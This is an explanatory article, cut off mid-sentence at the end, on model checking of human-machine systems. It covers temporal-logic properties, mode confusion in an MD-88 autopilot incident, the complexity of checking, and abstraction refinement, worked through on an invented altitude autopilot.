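# Model checking of human-machine systems: limits of complexity, choice of abstraction, and detection of unsafe operation

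## What model checking does, and what a model of people and machines contains

Model checking is a technique for deciding, by automatic and exhaustive search, whether an abstract model of a system, such as a chip or a program, satisfies a formal specification. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France founded the field independently in 1981, and they shared the 2007 Turing Award for it. If the model does not satisfy the specification, the algorithm described in their *Turing Lecture* returns an execution that shows the source of the problem. Engineers have used the method mostly on computer hardware and communication protocols. Since the 1990s researchers have also applied it to human-machine systems, in which the joint behaviour of people and automated equipment determines whether a task goes safely. Examples include a pilot with an autopilot and a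 nurse programming a drug pump.

### States, properties and counterexamples

A model in this sense consists of variables and rules for changing them. A state is an assignment of values to all the variables, and a transition is a step that the rules allow from one state to another. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a 2013 review of the field by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, illustrates this with a light and two switches. Each switch is up or down, and the light is on when exactly one of them is up. Three variables with two values each give eight assignments, but the switches determine whether the light is on, so only four can occur. A model checker has to examine only these four, which are called the reachable states.

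Analysts write the property in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what always, eventually or never happens. Four symbols are enough for most purposes. G means "in every state from here on" and F means "in some state, now or later"; A means "on every path" and E means "on at least one path". Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass (2011), in *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models*, wanted to know whether a driver with cruise control could run a red light. Their property is an "always" property:

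AG ¬(car at intersection ∧ light red ∧ car not stopped)

In words: on every path, in every state, it is not the case that the car is at the intersection, the light is red and the car is still moving. For an "eventually" property, take a medical syringe pump that the researchers Campos and Harrison modelled, a case which Bolton and colleagues retell in the review. The pump's interface had 54 states, and for each pair of them, X and Y, the two researchers checked:

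AG (interface in X ⇒ EF interface in Y)

Whenever the interface is in X, some sequence of steps leads to Y. This gives nearly three thousand formulas, and all of them held, so the user cannot get stuck on any screen of the modelled pump. Replacing EF with AF would make the much stronger claim that every sequence of steps leads to Y, which would be false for a pump that the user can leave alone.

The model checker starts from the initial states, applies every rule that can fire, stores each new state, and repeats this until a state violates the property or no new states appear. The search must end if the number of states is finite, which is why Clarke, in *Model Checking*, limits the method to systems that are finite-state or have finite-state abstractions (smaller models that leave out detail). If the search ends without finding a violation, the program has proved the property for the model.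 Otherwise it prints a counterexample, a sequence of states that violates the property. This is a path to one bad state for an "always" property, and a path that loops forever without reaching the required state for an AF property.

A counterexample can have only two steps. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives one from a model of a pilot working with a partly autonomous aircraft system. The active sensor is unreliable at both steps, and the pilot neither agrees nor disagrees with the message about it, although the design depended on a response.

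The difficulty is the number of states, which can double with each added two-valued variable. Twenty such variables can multiply it by about a million. This growth is called state explosion, and theorists have proved how hard it makes the checking problem in the worst case.

Analysts can also look for these faults by theorem proving, simulation or testing. In theorem proving, an analyst derives the property from axioms using a proof assistant. The derivation need not list states, so the size of the model matters less. When Bolton and colleagues wrote their review, highly trained experts had to guide such proofs, which the reviewers considered less likely to reveal a problem that no one had anticipated. Simulation runs a model through one scenario after another. It can handle much larger models but covers only the scenarios somebody runs. Testing uses the real machine and real people, so it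 avoids modeling errors, but it is slow and expensive. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, cite a prediction that an autonomous car would have to drive billions of miles before anyone could have confidence in its safety statistics.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, argues that complete exploration of a somewhat simplified model generally finds more problems than partial exploration of the real thing. However, his evidence comes from hardware and protocols, where the model does not have to include a simplified person. He wanted to use model checking alongside experiments with human operators and did not expect it to replace them. Later work has also combined it with other methods. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking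 and Agent-Based Simulation*, used it with simulation to find automation surprises early in design. The related work in *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) includes a framework that combines model checking, simulation-based testing and experiments for a handover task between a robot and a factory worker.

### Mode confusion

Much of the early interest in modeling people came from mode confusion, a failure in which an operator is mistaken about which mode the automation is in. Automated equipment usually has modes, and the same control can do different things in different modes. Confusion may arise because the display gives too little feedback or because the operator's mental model, or picture of how the equipment works, is wrong.

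Rushby's example comes from a NASA study by Palmer in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had clearance to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain dialled in 5,000, which armed the autopilot's altitude capture, the function that ends a climb at the chosen height. Near 5,000 feet the autopilot switched by itself into a levelling-off mode, which disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later the captain turned the vertical speed wheel. That returned the autopilot to a plain climb, with nothing armed to stop it. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed 5,000 feet. It levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only warning had been a small window on the panel going blank.

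To see whether a search would find this, Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, the pitch mode (four values) and whether capture was armed. A third variable stood for the pilot's belief about capture. The pilot in this model thinks that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude or the pilot disarms it. The property was that belief and machine agree:

AG (pilot believes capture is on ⇔ (capture armed ∨ autopilot levelling off))

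The search tool, Murφ, found a violation in 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. It occurs when the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears its target altitude, and the pilot then selects vertical speed, which is the same sequence that surprised the crew.

Rushby knew about the incident before building the model, so this first result is a rediscovery. The later results are better evidence for model checking. Leveson and Palmer had already found the same fault by reading a formal specification by hand, and had proposed a repair. Rushby put the repair into the model, ran the search again and found a new problem: selecting altitude hold now disarmed capture while the pilot still believed it was on. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this flaw, although their repaired specification contained it. Rushby changed the model once more and got a third counterexample, in which a second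 press of the capture button leads the pilot to believe that capture is off while the aircraft goes on levelling at the chosen altitude. After one more change, the pilot's beliefs matched the autopilot's behaviour, in a model with just seven reachable states. These results reveal little about the actual MD-88, because Rushby admits to having no idea whether the specification matches the real autopilot.

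To represent a forgetful pilot, Rushby added a rule to the same model that flips the pilot's belief at arbitrary moments, and errors appeared everywhere. He then added a light that shows whether capture is armed, and had the pilot look at it before every action. With these changes, the pilot's belief again matched the autopilot's state after each pilot action.

Analysts can also check for mode confusion without modeling what the operator believes. The 2013 review describes an infusion pump whose display should show one of three messages whenever the pump is delivering medicine. The search found a function key that replaced the message while delivery continued. Bolton and colleagues point out that an interface model of this kind can reveal a condition that might confuse someone, but cannot show that confusion will occur, because it doesn't include what the operator knows.

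Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, first presented the autopilot study in June 1999, at a workshop on human error and safety in Liège, Belgium. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann were working on the same problem at NASA's Ames Research Center, and *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) describes part of that work. Degani and Heymann drew the machine and the operator's mental model as two state diagrams and looked for mismatches between them, in systems that included an autopilot and a cruise control. Researchers took up the problem because investigators had linked several fatal crashes to crews' misunderstandings of cockpit automation, and simulator trials could cover only a small fraction of what a crew and an autopilot might do together.

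### The five parts of the model

A comparison of belief and machine can show that a pilot will be surprised. Whether the surprise leads to anything dangerous depends on what the pilot does next and on what is happening outside the aircraft, and that takes a larger model. Matthew Bolton and Ellen Bass, then at the University of Virginia, set out to build one that human factors engineers could use, since those engineers already describe operators' work in detail when they design procedures and displays. Bolton and Bass, in *Building a Formal Model of a Human-interactive System*, proposed an architecture in 2009 whose parts are easiest to see in the later cruise-control study:

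- The operator's goals, or "mission". The driver wants to go slowly, moderately fast or fast.
- The task model, a formal description of the activities and actions by which an operator pursues a goal. The driver has three tasks: keep to the desired speed, avoid merging traffic, respond to the traffic light.
- The interface, with its controls and displays. The car has an accelerator pedal with four positions, a brake, two cruise buttons and a speedometer.
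- The automation. This part tracks whether cruise control is on and at what speed, and manages the speed of the car.
- The environment, which holds the traffic light, a car that may or may not merge from a ramp, and the distance to the light in seven intervals.

The parts run side by side and communicate through shared variables. The task model takes input from the goals, the environment and the interface display. It sends actions to the interface, which exchanges information with the automation. In the car example, the driver acts once per interval, and then everything else updates. The light may change, traffic may arrive, and the car moves one interval closer unless it has stopped.

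In the model, the operator and interface change state independently, so the operator could press a button before the interface was able to register it, or let go too early. Bolton and Bass prevent this with two true-or-false variables, Ready and Submitted. When Ready is set, the operator acts and sets Submitted. The interface responds and clears Ready, the operator then clears Submitted, and the interface sets Ready again once it can take more input. This adds states to the model but keeps its parts separate, so an engineer can swap in a different interface or procedure and run the search again without rebuilding the rest.

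The task model divides activities into smaller activities and finally into single actions. Conditions determine when an activity may start, may repeat and is complete. Other rules determine whether its parts run in a set order, at the same time or as alternatives. Every activity and action is either ready (waiting), executing or done.

In the car example, the search found a sequence of events in which the car runs the red light. The driver reaches the desired speed and switches on cruise control. A car appears on the ramp, and the driver speeds up to get ahead of it. Then the light turns red, and the driver takes their foot off the accelerator. The car slows to the cruising speed, holds it, and goes through the intersection. The driver follows the task model at every step, and the cruise control works as its designers intended. The failure depends on all five parts of the model. For instance,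 without the merging car in the environment, this driver would have had no reason to exceed the cruising speed.

The human is the hardest part to model accurately. Wang and Pinto note that engineers design the machine and can use knowledge of the application to model the environment, while a model of a person has to account for psychological, neurological and social factors that are hard to describe formally. Most studies simplify drastically. Some model an operator who may take any valid action at any time, as Bolton and Bass did in their first work on a pain-medication pump. Others model an operator who follows the procedure, sometimes with a limited number of slips, or one who chooses actions by rules taken from theories of cognition. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) still found that work in this area relies mostly on static or normative human models.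 Its method simulates human cognition and learns a finite-state model from the resulting behaviour. All of these approaches raise the question of validity, the degree to which a model's behaviour agrees with that of the real system. An invalid model can produce false alarms and miss real faults.

### An altitude autopilot

An invented autopilot, simpler than any real one, is enough to show how the difficulties arise. It has the following variables.

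| Part of the model | Variable | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's goals | Target altitude | 0 to 40,000 feet in 100-foot steps (401 values) |
| Task model | Eight pilot actions | Each waiting, under way or done |
| Interface | None of its own; it displays the mode and both altitudes exactly | – |
| Automation | Mode | Six modes, among them climb, capture and hold |
| Environment | Current altitude | 0 to 40,000 feet in 100-foot steps (401 values) |

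The aircraft starts at or below its target, and the target stays the same for the whole run. The autopilot climbs one step of 100 feet at a time. Within three steps of the target it must enter capture mode, and it stays in that mode until it levels off at the target, so a late turn of a wheel like the MD-88 captain's has no effect. The property is that it never climbs past the target:

AG (current altitude ≤ target altitude)

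A person can see in a minute or so that this ought to hold, but a model checker has to establish it for every combination of altitudes, modes and half-finished pilot actions that can occur. Anyone relying on the result needs to know what can be checked, what a successful check implies about a real aircraft and its pilot, and how to detect in flight that the check no longer applies.

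## What has been proved about the cost of checking

The number of states in the autopilot model is the product of its modes, target altitudes, current altitudes and the three stages of each of the eight pilot actions:

6 × 401 × 401 × 3⁸ ≈ 6.3 billion

In about half of these states the aircraft is above its target, which should never happen, but the model checker can't rule them out in advance because it has to prove that they never occur. Storing one state takes 37 bits: nine for each altitude, three for the mode and two for each action. At five bytes per state, a full list would fill about 32 gigabytes, and a program that handled a million states per second would process the full list in under two hours.

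The engineer can add a second pilot, with another eight actions, by copying just one part of the model. This multiplies the number of states by 3⁸, or 6,561, to about 4.2 × 10¹³. The list of states would then fill roughly 290 terabytes, and the same program would run for 16 months.

A state of the whole system records the state of every part, so the number of system states can be as large as the product of the numbers of states of the parts. Two pilots who can each be at any of 6,561 stages of work give up to 6,561 × 6,561 combinations. Lomuscio and Raimondi, in *The complexity of model checking concurrent programs against CTLK specifications*, define the states of a parallel system as the product of the state sets of its components. Rules that connect the parts exclude some combinations, but finding out which ones generally takes a search.

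### Two ways to measure the input

Complexity theorists measure how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its input. In model checking, the input can be an explicit model, which lists every state and transition, or a compact description, which gives only the variables and rules of each part. Engineers write compact descriptions. For the same logic, this growth differs greatly between the two kinds of input.

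CTL is the branching-time logic used in the earlier formulas with A and E. In 1986, Clarke, Emerson and Sistla published an algorithm that checks a CTL formula against an explicit model in time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. To check AG (current altitude ≤ target altitude), the algorithm marks every state in which the aircraft is above its target altitude. It then marks every state with a transition to a marked state, and continues backwards until there are no new states to mark. The property fails if an initial state is marked. This pass needs to look at each transition only once, and a longer formula needs about one pass per operator.

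LTL, linear-time logic, describes single runs of a system, and a property holds if every run satisfies it. Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen give the cost as the size of the model times an exponential in the length of the formula. They also show how much a formula can ask for. Take a map of cities joined by one-way roads, and ask whether some route visits every city exactly once. This is a famous NP-complete problem: it is easy to check a proposed route, but no one knows a fast way to find one on every map. Make each city a state and each road a transition, add a dead-end state where a route can stop, and check this formula, in which X means "in the next state":

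¬ ⋀ (F city ∧ G (city ⇒ X G ¬city)), with one clause for each city

An LTL formula can express the claim that no run visits every city exactly once. Any route that does so is a counterexample, so a fast LTL checker would also quickly determine whether such a route exists.

LTL checking is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input (like n² or n³), however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in PSPACE, in the sense that every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time.

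With a compact description, CTL checking becomes PSPACE-complete as well. Cheng (1995), in *Complexity Results for Model Checking*, proved that polynomial memory is enough for both CTL and LTL whenever the state space is at most exponentially larger than the description. The older algorithms would have needed exponential memory. Lomuscio and Raimondi extended the result to CTLK, which adds what each agent knows. In CTLK an agent knows a fact if it is true in every state that looks the same to that agent. For the pilot in the MD-88 incident, an analyst could require

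AG (capture disarmed ⇒ K_pilot capture disarmed)

The design fails this test if the pilot sees the same thing in another reachable state where capture is still armed. Adding knowledge operators does not put the checking problem in a harder complexity class.

| Logic | Explicit model | Compact description of parallel parts |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | P-complete; time ∝ model × formula | PSPACE-complete |
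| CTLK | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete; time ∝ model × exponential of formula | PSPACE-complete |

The right-hand column matters more for human-machine systems. The autopilot's property has a single temporal operator, so the formula adds almost nothing to the computation in either logic. But Lomuscio and Raimondi report that checking CTL against parallel programs is PSPACE-complete even when the formula is fixed and only the system grows.

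### What PSPACE-completeness rules out

A PSPACE algorithm can use very little memory and still take too long to be useful. To check whether one state can reach another in at most 2ᵏ steps, a program can try every possible midpoint and repeat the check on each half of the path, reusing the same memory. For the autopilot this takes 37 levels of halving, each storing only a few 37-bit states, so the whole search fits in under a kilobyte. But it could run for hundreds of orders of magnitude longer than the age of the universe. Practical model checkers instead use more memory to save time, by storing the states they have seen.

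Nobody has ruled out a method that is fast and also uses little memory. Every problem in P is also in PSPACE, and most theorists believe that PSPACE is larger, but this has not been proved. NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, lies between the two, so a proof that P equals PSPACE would also show that P equals NP. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, described P versus NP as unsolved on 3 December 2026, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

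Researchers have made limited progress in proving that some problems need more time than memory. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) showed that any computation of t steps can run in memory of about √(t log t). Some problems solvable in memory proportional to n therefore need nearly n² time, whereas earlier general bounds reached only about n log n. Separating P from PSPACE requires a gap larger than every polynomial. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof provides no technique for separating the ordinary complexity classes.

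No algorithm can check CTL properties of every compact model in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE. For some richer logics, the bound is unconditional. Lomuscio and Raimondi note that checking the μ-calculus, in which analysts can define properties by nested recursion, is EXPTIME-complete for parallel programs. Theorists have known since the 1960s that EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, is larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem.

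### What a person adds

The results so far assume a finite model. But people have reaction times, work with moving vehicles, have thoughts that instruments can't measure, and cooperate with others who see different displays. Modeling any of these can make the state space infinite, and modeling some of them makes the problem undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer correctly on every input, however much time and memory it has.

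Of the additions considered here, clocks complicate checking the least. A rule such as "the pilot responds within ten seconds" needs a clock that can show any real number, which gives the model infinitely many states. Alur and Dill showed in 1994 that timed automata, which are finite state machines with such clocks, can still be checked. Their method groups clock readings by whole seconds and by the order of the clocks' fractional parts, because finer differences don't affect whether the rules are met. Deciding whether a state can be reached is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity class as without clocks. However, clocks can greatly increase the number of states to check. With three clocks and limits of up to ten seconds, the standard bound is about 511,000 groups for every state of the original model.

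Checking is even harder when the system includes continuous motion. A hybrid automaton has modes, as the autopilot does, and variables such as altitude that change at a different rate in each mode. Whether it can reach a given mode is undecidable in general. The proof uses a simple two-counter computer that can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether it is zero. Minsky proved in the 1960s that such machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can tell in every case whether one will halt.

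A hybrid automaton can imitate the counter machine by storing the count n as a variable x = 2⁻ⁿ. Adding one to the count means halving x. The automaton starts a second variable y at zero, lets x fall at rate 2 while y rises at rate 1, and stops when x reaches zero. Now y equals half of the old x and replaces it. Swapping the rates doubles the value, which subtracts one from the count. The count is zero when the variable equals 1. The other counter's variable stays constant during these steps. If the automaton has one mode for each step of the program, it reaches the mode "halted" exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that decides whether a hybrid automaton can reach a given mode would therefore solve the halting problem.

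This argument depends on perfect precision. After a hundred additions the variable is below 10⁻³⁰, which is too small for any altimeter to distinguish from zero. Rounding altitudes to steps of 100 feet, as the invented autopilot does, makes the model finite and the question decidable. Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya found in 1995 that the question is also decidable for some models with exact values, for example those in which each variable's rate of change stays within fixed bounds and the variable is reset whenever those bounds change.

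A hidden mental state causes this kind of trouble when the machine must choose its actions without seeing that state. Rushby's model of the MD-88 didn't have this problem, because the model checker could read the variable for the pilot's belief like any other. But suppose an autopilot should hand over control only to an attentive pilot, and can observe only the pilot's button presses. Engineers model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which actions have random effects and observations reveal only part of the state. The autopilot's best summary of the past is the probability that the pilot is attentive, which can be any number from 0 to 1 even though the pilot has just two states.

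Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy for a POMDP reaches a goal with more than a given probability when there is no time limit. A time limit makes the problem decidable because only finitely many sequences of observations can occur. Two possible observations per step give about a million sequences after 20 steps and a trillion after 40. A fixed limit on the controller's memory also makes the problem decidable.

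Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express that a team of agents has a strategy to achieve a goal whatever everyone else does. Checking ATL takes polynomial time on an explicit model in which all agents see the full state. *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2021) explains that the problem becomes undecidable when agents see different things and remember the whole past. For a single agent, a checker can track the set of states the agent considers possible, and a finite model has finitely many such sets. In a team, each member must also allow for what the others think possible, what they think about that member's view, and so on, and in general no finite record can capture all of this.

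Memory can let agents do things they otherwise couldn't. Ferrando and Malvone describe a Mars rover that has to photograph a rock and then drive back from the same spot. A rover without memory must take the same action every time it is in the same state, so it can't do both, but one that remembers taking the photograph can.

Restricting agents to strategies without memory makes the problem decidable, because there are finitely many strategies to try. But an agent with two choices in each of 100 distinguishable situations has 2¹⁰⁰ strategies, or about 10³⁰. The problem is also decidable when agents can share information only in limited ways or when all actions are public. Ferrando and Malvone instead search for parts of the model in which the agents see everything, and combine the results with ordinary model checking. Any answer this procedure gives is correct, but sometimes it gives none.

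### Searching without listing every state

For finite models, several techniques return the same verdict as a full search for much less work. None of them changes the worst case.

Symbolic model checking stores sets of states instead of single states. McMillan (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, represented each set by a binary decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one bit of the state at a time, ends in "in the set" or "not in the set", and merges branches that continue identically. One operation on the diagrams finds all the successors of the states in a set.

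The size of the diagram depends on the order in which it tests the bits. One example is a diagram for the set of states in which one nine-bit altitude is at most another. If it tests the leading bit of both numbers, then the next bit of both, and so on, it needs fewer than 30 nodes. If it tests all of the first number before any of the second, it needs a separate branch for each value of the first number, and so over 500 nodes. For 32-bit numbers, the corresponding figures are under 100 and over four billion.

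McMillan proved that for circuits of bounded width, the diagram for the transition rules grows only polynomially while the number of states grows exponentially. He also applied the method to a commercial multiprocessor's protocol for keeping copies of data consistent, and found subtle errors caused by long sequences of events that random simulation would have been very unlikely to produce. *Compositional Reasoning in Model Checking* (Berezin, Campos and Clarke, 1998) reports that the technique had by then handled models with as many as 10¹²⁰ states. Engineers had used it to verify several systems, including an aircraft controller.

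The autopilot with two pilots has only 10¹³ states, but that doesn't guarantee it can be checked, because checking depends on the size of the diagrams. Berezin and colleagues warn that these can also grow exponentially, mainly when many processes interact. For some functions, the diagram is too large in any order of questions. Bryant proved in 1991 that the middle bit of a product of two numbers needs an exponentially large diagram in every order.

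Partial-order reduction avoids exploring every order of steps when the order makes no difference. Suppose a pilot's eight actions are independent, and each goes from waiting to under way to done. Together they can reach 6,561 combinations of these states. If neither the property nor the rest of the model depends on the order of the steps, the checker can follow just one order, which passes through 17 states. McMillan's thesis develops a related method, which unfolds a network of events without putting independent ones in sequence, and uses it to look for hazards in a circuit. Partial-order reduction saves nothing when every step affects the next. In Bolton and Bass's architecture, the operator and the interface exchange signals around every action, so those two parts have few independent steps.

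Symmetry reduces the number of states to check if components are interchangeable. With ten identical drones, the checker may need to look at only one of up to 3.6 million rearrangements of a state. With two identical pilots, the reduction is at most a factor of two, and with a captain and a first officer who have different duties, there is none. For replicated hardware, McMillan proved properties of the multiprocessor protocol for any number of processors. The user first had to supply a process that summarizes the behavior of an arbitrary number of processors, because the tool could check such a summary but not generate one.

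Berezin and colleagues also describe assume-guarantee reasoning, which verifies each component separately under assumptions about the rest. For example, an analyst might prove the autopilot safe on the assumption that the pilot never changes the target during capture. This avoids building the combined model, but someone must then show that the pilot will behave as assumed.

Bounded model checking, introduced by Biere, Cimatti, Clarke and Zhu in 1999, looks for counterexamples of limited length. The program writes out k steps of the model as a logical formula that has a solution if and only if some violation occurs within those steps. A SAT solver then searches for a solution. This is a good way to find mistakes. The autopilot may start at any altitude up to its target, so a faulty capture rule would probably show up within a few steps, in a formula with a few hundred basic variables.

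Proving that there is no fault requires a bound large enough to cover every reachable state. A climb from the ground to 40,000 feet takes 400 steps, which means about 15,000 variables. Other models need a much larger bound. A 37-bit counter has as many bits as the autopilot's state but passes through 137 billion values before it repeats.

Satisfiability, the problem that SAT solvers work on, is itself NP-complete. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for a basic form of satisfiability (3-SAT) needs time exponential in the number of variables, n. The new algorithm takes time 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n), as Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For a million variables, this exponent is still about 0.97n, multiplied by an unknown constant. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026)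 that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method in today's solvers, which learn a new constraint from each dead end.

### Worst cases and ordinary designs

Model checkers were already finding real faults, although theorists had long known that model checking for linear temporal logic (LTL) is PSPACE-complete. Demri and Schnoebelen (2002) tried to explain why in *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases*. The usual explanation was that only the formula makes the running time exponential, and that engineers write simple formulas, with temporal operators nested at most two or three deep. The paper's theorems only partly support this explanation. LTL model checking drops to NP-complete when the formula has no nested temporal operators, but it remains PSPACE-complete even when the formula uses only one basic fact.

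Simple formulas also can't explain why checking succeeds on compact models, where it is hard even for a fixed property, so the explanation has to lie in the designs. The hardness proofs use models that imitate arbitrary computations, and few engineers design autopilots that way. McMillan's theorem on bounded-width circuits identifies one structure that makes checking easier, but for most designs the only evidence that checking is practical comes from experience. Fortnow writes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that he now teaches NP-completeness as a starting point for trying other approaches, because current tools solve many practical instances well.

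The theorems show that no tool can decide every hybrid model, and nobody should expect a tool to be fast on every compact model. But a theorem about how the difficulty of checking grows does not predict how hard a particular design will be to check. The number of states determines this only for methods that visit states one by one. An engineer usually has to run the checker to find out, and a quick result for a model with one pilot is weak evidence that the same model will be manageable with two.

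## Abstraction: which details can be dropped without losing the conclusion

The altitude autopilot has about 6.3 billion states, largely because the model records two exact altitudes. A person reading its rules would ignore most of that detail, because a climb from 2,000 to 5,000 feet works like one from 12,000 to 15,000, and only the last few hundred feet need any thought. Abstraction does this systematically. The engineer merges states of the detailed model, or drops some of its variables, and checks the smaller model. The result is useful only if there is a reason why it also holds for the detailed model.

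The autopilot's mode and the aircraft's altitude change together at each step, and both changes depend on the values before the step. An aircraft within three steps of its target therefore rises another 100 feet as the mode changes from climb to capture. The pilot can select another mode only while the aircraft is more than three steps below the target. A run that starts at the target starts in hold mode.

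An abstraction begins with a mapping h, which assigns each detailed state s to an abstract state h(s). A first attempt for the autopilot keeps the mode and the pilot's actions, and replaces the two altitudes with a single variable that indicates whether the aircraft is below, at or above its target. A state in climb mode at 4,600 feet with a target of 5,000 becomes "climb, below", as does every other climb-mode state with the same pilot actions and an altitude below the target. This mapping leaves 6 × 3 × 3⁸ = 118,098 states.

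The abstract model has a transition from a to b if at least one detailed state in a has a transition to a detailed state in b. An abstract state is initial if it contains an initial detailed state, and it violates the property if it contains a detailed state that does. This model is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the detailed model can do, and possibly more.

### What carries over

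Suppose the detailed model can reach a violation. Then it has a run

s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ

from an initial state to a state that violates the property. By the rule for transitions,

h(s₀) → h(s₁) → … → h(sₙ)

is a run of the abstract model, and it also leads from an initial state to a violation. An exhaustive search of the abstract model would find it. If that search finds no violation, the detailed model cannot reach one either.

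The proof doesn't require the detailed model to be finite. Engineers can therefore prove some hybrid systems safe by finding a suitable finite abstraction, even though no algorithm can decide safety for all hybrid systems.

Rushby relied on an informal version of this argument for the MD-88. His model allows the aircraft to arrive at its altitude and then approach it, or to approach it several times in a row. He left these impossible sequences in because if the looser model has no flaw, a tighter one with fewer behaviours has none either. He limited the claim to safety properties, which state that something never happens.

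A claim that something eventually happens on every path also carries over, provided the detailed model always has a next step. However, merging states often makes such a claim false in the abstract model. The state "climb, below" has a transition to itself, because a step from 2,000 to 2,100 feet starts and ends below a target of 5,000. The abstract aircraft can repeat this step forever and never reach the target, whereas an uninterrupted climb in the detailed model takes at most 400 steps.

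A "can reach" property that holds in an over-approximation may not hold in the detailed model. One example is the claim that a pilot can get from capture mode back to climb mode. The abstract state "capture, below" contains every combination of capture mode with an altitude under the target, including some with the aircraft 50 steps below it. The detailed model never reaches those combinations, but the transition rule includes them, and the pilot may select climb in them. The abstract model therefore has a transition from capture to climb that no pilot could use.

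To prove that something is reachable, an engineer needs an under-approximation, which contains only behaviour that the detailed model also has. The engineer can build one by including a transition from group a to group b only if every detailed state in a has a transition to some state in b. The detailed model can then follow any abstract path, whichever state in the first group it starts from. This rule is often too strict to be useful. From some states in "climb, below" the aircraft stays in climb mode, and from others it enters capture, so neither transition qualifies. The under-approximation then has no transition out of "climb, below", and the engineer can't use it to show that the aircraft ever reaches its target.

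A bisimulation gives exact results for both kinds of property. It merges two states only if they agree on every fact the property mentions and have transitions into the same groups of merged states.

| Abstraction | When a has a transition to b | "Never" result carries over | "Can reach" result carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | Some state in a has one | Yes | No |
| Under-approximation | Every state in a has one | No | Yes |
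| Bisimulation | Some state in a has one, and then every state in a does | Yes | Yes |

The autopilot's rules depend only on the distance to the target, so reachable states with the same distance, mode and pilot actions are bisimilar and can be merged. With 401 possible distances, this gives about 15.8 million states, 400 times fewer than the original. But the merge is exact only if the pilot's behaviour doesn't depend on the altitude itself. The MD-88 captain in Rushby's example called for flaps up at 3,500 feet and for slats in at 4,000, so a task model that included those calls would have to keep the altitude.

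An engineer can also use an over-approximation and an under-approximation together, and get an answer of yes, no or inconclusive. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a special case of a logic with any number of truth values, and shows that the computation needed for checking grows only linearly as values are added. The logic expresses claims about strategies, for example that an autopilot can keep the aircraft from overshooting whatever the pilot does. A sound proof of that claim needs a mixture of the two approximations, because the model must include every move the pilot might make but only those autopilot moves that are certain to be available.

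### Refining the autopilot model

The search of the 118,098-state model reports an overshoot. To avoid building the detailed model first, tools often abstract each part separately, and the overshoot comes from doing this. The automation's next mode depends on whether the aircraft is within three steps of its target, but the abstract model records only "below". The mode may therefore stay in climb or change to capture. Similarly, one step up from "below" may lead to "below" or to "at". Together the two parts allow this run:

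climb, below → climb, at → above

In the first step, the mode stays in climb, which requires the aircraft to be at least four steps from its target. The aircraft also reaches the target in that step, which requires it to be one step away. No detailed state meets both conditions, so this is a spurious counterexample (Rushby calls it a "false drop"), a violation that exists in the abstraction but not in the detailed model. Abstracting the parts separately remains sound because it can only add behaviour.

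Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated the response to such false alarms. Their tool derives an initial abstraction from the control structure of the program under test and checks it. If the check passes, the property holds. If it fails, the tool tries to replay the counterexample in the detailed model. If the replay succeeds, the fault is real. Otherwise, the tool finds the point where the replay cannot continue, splits an abstract state there, and checks again.

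For the autopilot, the replay fails at the first step because "below" contains states with different next modes. Splitting "below" into "far" (four or more steps below the target) and "near" (one to three steps below) fixes this and gives a model with 6 × 4 × 3⁸ = 157,464 states. From "climb, far" the aircraft can now move only to "far" or "near", and from "climb, near" the mode must change to capture. No run reaches "climb, at", and the search finds no overshoot. By the proof above, the model with 6.3 billion states has no overshoot either.

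The dividing line could also be one or two steps below the target. A line four steps below would fail, because "near" would again include a state from which the mode stays in climb.

If the detailed model is finite, this refinement loop must end, because each round splits at least one abstract state and the number of states is limited. In the worst case, it ends with the detailed model. Finding the coarsest split that removes a given counterexample is NP-hard, so tools use heuristics. Clarke and colleagues kept their abstract models small by allowing many degrees of detail for each variable, so a refinement did not have to restore a variable in full. Before such tools, abstraction was mostly done by hand. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, the journal version of their work, still describes it as typically a manual process requiring considerable creativity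 and insight.

Now suppose the designers let the pilot cancel capture. Turning the vertical speed wheel during capture puts the autopilot into "plain climb", a mode that has no capture and is one of the three the example hasn't used so far. The search again reports an overshoot, and this time the replay succeeds:

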